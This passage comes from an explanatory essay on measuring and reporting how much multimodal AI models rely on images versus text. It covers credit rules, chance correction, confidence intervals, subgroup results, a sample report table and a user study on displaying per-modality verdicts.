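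Suppose the tester also runs the invented test without the question text. The model scores 40% with the image and options and 30% with the options alone.

| Credit rule | Image | Question | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the full input | 24 points | 36 points | 40% |
| Gain when added to the options alone | 10 points | 22 points | 31% |
| Shapley value | 17 points | 29 points | 37% |

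All three shares come from the same four accuracies (76, 52, 40 and 30%), which also give an interaction of +14 points. The rules measure different things, and the first row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know what happens if an image fails to load.

By default, authors should therefore report how many points of accuracy the model loses when the image is removed, without a percentage share. They can also publish a share if they name the rule used to calculate it and report the four accuracies.

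If reliance measurements differ because they used different replacements for an input or measured different outcomes, arithmetic can't reconcile them. Reporting results for a second replacement, such as an image from a similar question, would show readers how much the result depends on the first replacement.

### Chance and scaling

Chance correction subtracts 25 points from both accuracies, so it leaves the 24-point gain unchanged, but it changes ratios a lot. Without images, the invented model keeps 68% of its accuracy (52 / 76) but only 53% of its accuracy above chance (27 / 51). By default, papers should state the chance level and report the gain in points. They can add a ratio if they also give its formula.

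Another option is to make lucky guesses rare. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* presents each multiple-choice question with its options in several rotated orders and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. This lowers the score from random guessing from about 25% to 0.38%, which makes low image-free scores much easier to interpret. However, a four-option question takes four calls, and the rule also penalises a model that can answer the question but does so inconsistently.

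Another drawback of percentage shares is that 50% looks like a target. The right balance depends on the questions, and relying on an input can lower accuracy, so equal reliance isn't a sensible goal. *PURE* (2026) tests ten models on matching listings by their images and titles. In a task about which matching rule applies, removing the images lowered average accuracy by 17.5 points, while removing the titles raised it by 8.2 points, with gains for all ten models.

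Even there, "use titles less" would be poor advice. The improvement came from listings where no rule applied, and removing the titles lowered accuracy where the correct answer was a specific rule for rejecting a match. The models apparently treated unimportant differences in wording as real conflicts, and a developer would want to fix that without losing the useful information in the titles.

### Repeats, uncertainty and subgroups

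The easiest way to check for random variation is to repeat the run with images and count the changes, as De Curtò and colleagues did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Suppose correctness changes on 60 questions, or 6%, when the tester repeats the invented test. The change on 32% of questions when the images are missing is then clearly more than noise, but the 40 questions that the model gets right only without the image could easily be noise.

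More repeats make the result for each question steadier, but they don't add questions. If a tester ran the 1,000 questions five times and treated the results as 5,000 independent questions, the interval would wrongly shrink from 3.2 points to about 1.4.

Several questions about one image, or several images of one patient, cause the same problem. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues had 44,786 trials but only 293 patients, so they calculated their intervals by resampling patients. The interval for the 20.94% figure is about ±1.2 points. It would have been about ±0.4 points if they had treated the trials as independent.

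*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. The default should be a 95% interval for the paired difference, computed by resampling the largest unit that questions share, such as the image or the patient.

Averages can also hide large differences between subgroups. In the study by Xun and colleagues, images added 5.7 points to the average accuracy of commercial models on questions for physicians, and 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses. The nurses' questions relied mostly on charts, and the text rarely revealed what a chart showed. But only 36 of the image questions came from the nurses' examination, so a single model's interval would be nearly 20 points either way. Ahmed and colleagues found gains between 1.2 and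 77.3 points across ten domains.

The result for a subgroup can be the opposite of the overall result. In the X-ray test, the model's answers changed less often on average when it had the report. But for questions about support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, its answers changed on 11.03% of trials with the report and 1.44% without it. Without the report, the model answered "yes" to almost every question about devices, whatever the image showed.

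Authors should choose the subgroups before running the test, with image type and answer format as the defaults, and report how many questions each contains. A subgroup of 100 questions with the same proportions as the invented test would have an interval of about 10 points either way, so smaller groups are useful mainly for suggesting what to test next.

### The finished report

The table shows what the tester in the example could publish. Its 95% intervals assume that every question has its own image.

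| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version and dates; same reasoning effort, length limit and prompt in every run |
| Inputs | One image per question; question and four options kept in every run; no captions; text inside an image counts as image |
| Replacement | Image left out without telling the model; prompt published |
| Outcome | Correct option chosen |
| Right with and without the image | 480 |
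| Right only with the image | 280 |
| Right only without the image | 40 |
| Never right | 200 |
| Accuracy with images | 76% (chance 25%) |
| Image-free accuracy | 52% (chance 25%) |
| Gain from images | 24 points (20.8 to 27.2) |
| Questions on which correctness changed | 32% without the image; 6% when repeated with it |
| Questions on which the answer changed | 41% without the image |
| Refusals, counted as wrong | 0 with images; 80 without |
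| Blocked, cut-off or unreadable answers | 0 in every run |
| Gain on 300 charts | 51.7 points (45.3 to 58.1) |
| Gain on 500 photographs | 13.0 points (9.1 to 16.9) |
| Gain on 200 medical scans | 10.0 points (4.0 to 16.0) |

The subgroup rows may matter most to a buyer. Charts make up less than a third of the questions but account for 155 of the 240 extra correct answers. A clinic that saw only the overall gain would overestimate how much the model gets from scans. The low figure for scans could be due to either the model or the questions.

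### A minimum and a fuller version

Anyone who can send questions to a closed model can produce that table. It takes three runs, two with images and one without, so 1,000 questions require 3,000 calls. The tester needs only the model's written answers and the answer key.

A fuller report would run all four combinations of image and question text five times each, which takes 20,000 calls. Also testing each example with five images from similar questions brings the total to 25,000. The report could then include results from the credit rules, the interaction between image and text, steadier results for single questions, and results for a second type of replacement image.

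| Version | What the tester needs from the model | Calls for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Written answers | 3,000 |
| Fuller report | Written answers | 25,000 |
| InterSHAP | Output probabilities | 4,000 |
| MM-SHAP with 40 input pieces | Output probabilities | 81,000 |
| EMAP | A score for every possible answer | 1,000,000 |

If the model returns probabilities, the fuller report already includes the runs that InterSHAP needs. The two methods that require the most computation make more sense for research on a few hundred examples than as a condition of publication. Rotating four answer options would quadruple the calls needed for the minimum report, to 12,000.

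Measuring reliance takes more computation as the number of modalities grows, but a norm's minimum requirement can stay practical. Testing every combination would take about 8.4 million runs for each example in the largest dataset used by Rheude and colleagues, which has 23 modalities.

A rule that takes less compute is to run the full input twice, remove each modality once, and then remove them all together. This requires five runs for a test with pictures and sound and 26 runs for one with 23 modalities. The final run is meant to detect overlap like the one Kang and colleagues found between pictures and sound. The rule would still miss some overlaps, for example between two modalities out of 23, so authors should also test removing any groups of modalities that they expect to carry the same information.

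### Showing modality-level advice to users

A developer might go further by showing users, with every answer, what each modality suggests. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that tested whether this helps people decide when to accept an AI system's advice.

The 240 participants, who all had experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's overall verdict. Half of them also saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Within each half, 60 participants got written explanations and 60 didn't. Three car experts determined the right answers.

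The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the advice was right.

| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
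| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Explanations raised it by 2.9 points, which was significant (one-sided p = 0.025). All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

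The separate verdicts made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Since the advice was usually right, following it more often produced slightly more correct decisions, but participants got no better at telling right advice from wrong. With a less reliable system, the same display could make decisions worse.

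The effect came entirely from cases where the two verdicts agreed. There, the display raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both rates barely changed when the verdicts disagreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

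The experiment's results for wrong advice depend on few examples, because only 16 of the 64 cars came with wrong advice, and half of those had agreeing verdicts. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right. In a real system, disagreement might predict errors well enough to be a useful warning.

The display also showed what each modality suggested on its own, not how much the overall verdict relied on it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a published table of reliance figures would help someone choose a model. It is a good reason to test any display that shows reliance beside individual answers before giving it to users, and to measure how often users reject wrong advice as well as how often they are right.
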